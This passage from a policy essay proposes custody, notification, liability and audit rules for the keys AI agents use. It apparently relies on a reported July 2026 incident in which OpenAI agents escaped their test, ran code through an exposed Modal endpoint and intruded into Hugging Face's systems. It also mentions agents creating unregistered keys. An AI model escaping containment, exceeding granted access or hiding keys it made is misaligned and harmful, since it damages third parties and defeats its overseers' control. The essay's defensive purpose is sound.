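This requires someone to be available at all hours. Two engineers who split the duty would each be on call for 4,380 hours a year. Most small companies couldn't sustain that, but they could give the finance manager a button that blocks the agent, or have a monitoring program block it automatically. The engineers could do the rest in the morning and find out then whether the alarm was false.

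The usefulness of a time limit also depends on which event starts it. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test around 9 July 2026 and were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's staff connected the intrusion to their own test only on the weekend of 18 July. A limit that started when they made that connection would have begun days after the intrusion ended.

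Starting the clock at the first alert is stricter and gives companies less reason to delay a diagnosis. Companies still need monitoring, because the clock never starts without an alert. Lowenstein Sandler sensibly recommends practising for an incident in which the company doesn't know at first that its own agent is responsible.

### Notice to customers and authorities

OpenAI notified Hugging Face on 20 July, 11 days after the escape and after Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to the FBI. Earlier notice might have spared Hugging Face some of the investigation. Notice matters even more when thieves have taken a customer's token, because sometimes only the customer can cancel the token.

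Existing reporting duties are narrower. Once the high-risk rules apply, companies that use high-risk AI will have to report serious incidents immediately to the system's provider and then to the authorities, according to Blue Note Logic. EU financial firms already have to report major technology incidents. A firm could lose control of a key without having to report it under either rule.

The disclosure rule should cover only keys that give access to other people's data or money, and keys whose loss leaves customers unable to recover their own data. A 15-minute token that expired before anyone could use it wouldn't have to be announced. If a company had to announce every leaked token, its customers would soon tire of the warnings, and some would ignore one that mattered.

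Companies may also fear that an early notice will be wrong. DORA offers a solution, because the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2024) provides for an initial notification, an intermediate report and a final report. The first message to customers need only name the affected service and the secrets they should replace.

A harder problem is that companies might search less carefully for leaks if they have to announce the ones they find. Regulators could reduce this incentive by treating leaks that companies report promptly more leniently than leaks that regulators discover themselves, though some companies would still prefer not to look.

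### Can small operators comply?

Five rules are a lot for a company with two engineers. DORA takes account of a firm's size, risk and complexity, and firms under its simplified regime need to write only one policy, on information security. A custody rule could similarly accept, for example, a one-page register from small companies.

It would be better to base custody duties on what an agent's keys can open than on the size of the company. A three-person company whose agent can decrypt a million medical records could do more harm than a large retailer whose agent sends newsletters. A small company that finds the duties too burdensome can keep the agent away from its most sensitive keys, or rent a key management service that already has delays and logs.

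The time limit is the rule a small operator is most likely to break, because it is hard to hire a third engineer for one night a month. Automatic blocking makes the limit feasible, but a false alarm will occasionally cause an outage.

### Who should be bound

An agent's operator often rents the model from one company, the agent from another and the servers from a third. Current rules put most of the burden on the customer at the end of this chain. DORA makes a financial firm fully responsible for its technology providers. Microsoft's list of the PCI DSS duties that remain with its cloud customers includes generating, storing and replacing keys. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found that no jurisdiction had a liability framework specifically for agents. They note that the EU AI Act doesn't settle who is responsible when an agent exceeds its delegated authority.

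If the customer is responsible, an injured person knows whom to complain to. But the customer can't prevent every failure. PocketOS could have kept a powerful token away from its agent, but only Railway could delay deletions in its own system. Drift's customers couldn't have known that intruders had been inside Salesloft's GitHub account for months.

It is fairer to give each party the duties that match its powers:

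| Party | What it controls | What it should have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model, and any sessions it stores | Limit how long it keeps sessions, and report leaks of them |
| Agent's vendor | The agent's software and customers' tokens | Cancel a customer's tokens on request, and report thefts |
| Cloud provider | How keys and data are deleted | Delay deletions, and offer narrow permissions |
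| Operator | Which keys the agent can use, and for what | Name owners, keep recovery copies and practise cancelling access |

One company may appear in several rows. OpenAI was both the developer and the operator of the agents that escaped in July. Other companies were also involved. According to Lowenstein Sandler, one agent first ran code on the servers of Modal, a cloud company, through an access point that a Modal customer had left open to anyone on the internet. Modal replied that its own systems had not been breached.

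Under the division above, OpenAI would be responsible for letting the agents escape, and Modal's customer for leaving its access point open. Modal might share some blame if its service made that mistake easy. The danger is that the companies will blame one another and delay a resolution for Hugging Face.

The operator should therefore be liable first to anyone its agent harms, and then recover part of the cost from the other parties. This works for a small operator only if the law prevents large providers from using standard contracts to escape their own duties. Otherwise, the company with the least control over the system could be left paying for everyone's mistakes.

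### What an auditor could check

According to AWS's *PCI DSS Security Maturity Model*, PCI DSS assessors examine documents, observe processes and interview staff. An auditor of agents could use the same methods, but should start with the data instead of the key register, because a key that an agent made without telling anyone won't be in the register.

Suppose 10% of a company's encrypted files depend on unregistered keys. An auditor who picks 20 files at random and asks which key opens each one has a 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88% chance of finding at least one such file. The other tests are just as practical:

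| Rule | Test | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Ask the owner of each sampled key to disable a harmless test key of the same kind | The owner can't do it |
| Recovery copy | Choose an old backup and watch the shareholders open it | They need the agent or the original key |
| Permissions and logs | Use the agent's login to try to extend its access and delete a test log entry | Either attempt succeeds |
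| Time limit | Report a pretend leak without warning, and time the response | An old credential works after the deadline |
| Notice | Compare past incidents with the messages sent to customers | The company failed to warn someone whose data was at risk |

The auditor should also pick one of the agent's actions, such as a refund, and ask the staff to trace it from the original instruction to the payment. Lowenstein Sandler asks whether a company's logs allow this, and whether they distinguish people's actions from the agent's.

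*Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission discussion site, points out that a record of an approval doesn't show what the reviewer knew at the time. The auditor should ask to see the request as it appeared on the reviewer's screen and find out how long the reviewer spent on it. Someone who approved 140 requests in ten minutes provided no real oversight.

An operator's auditor can confirm that the operator asked a vendor to cancel a token and that the token no longer works, but not whether the vendor left other customers' tokens in the same exposed place. The vendor therefore needs its own audit, and the operator should ask for the results before connecting the agent to anything important.
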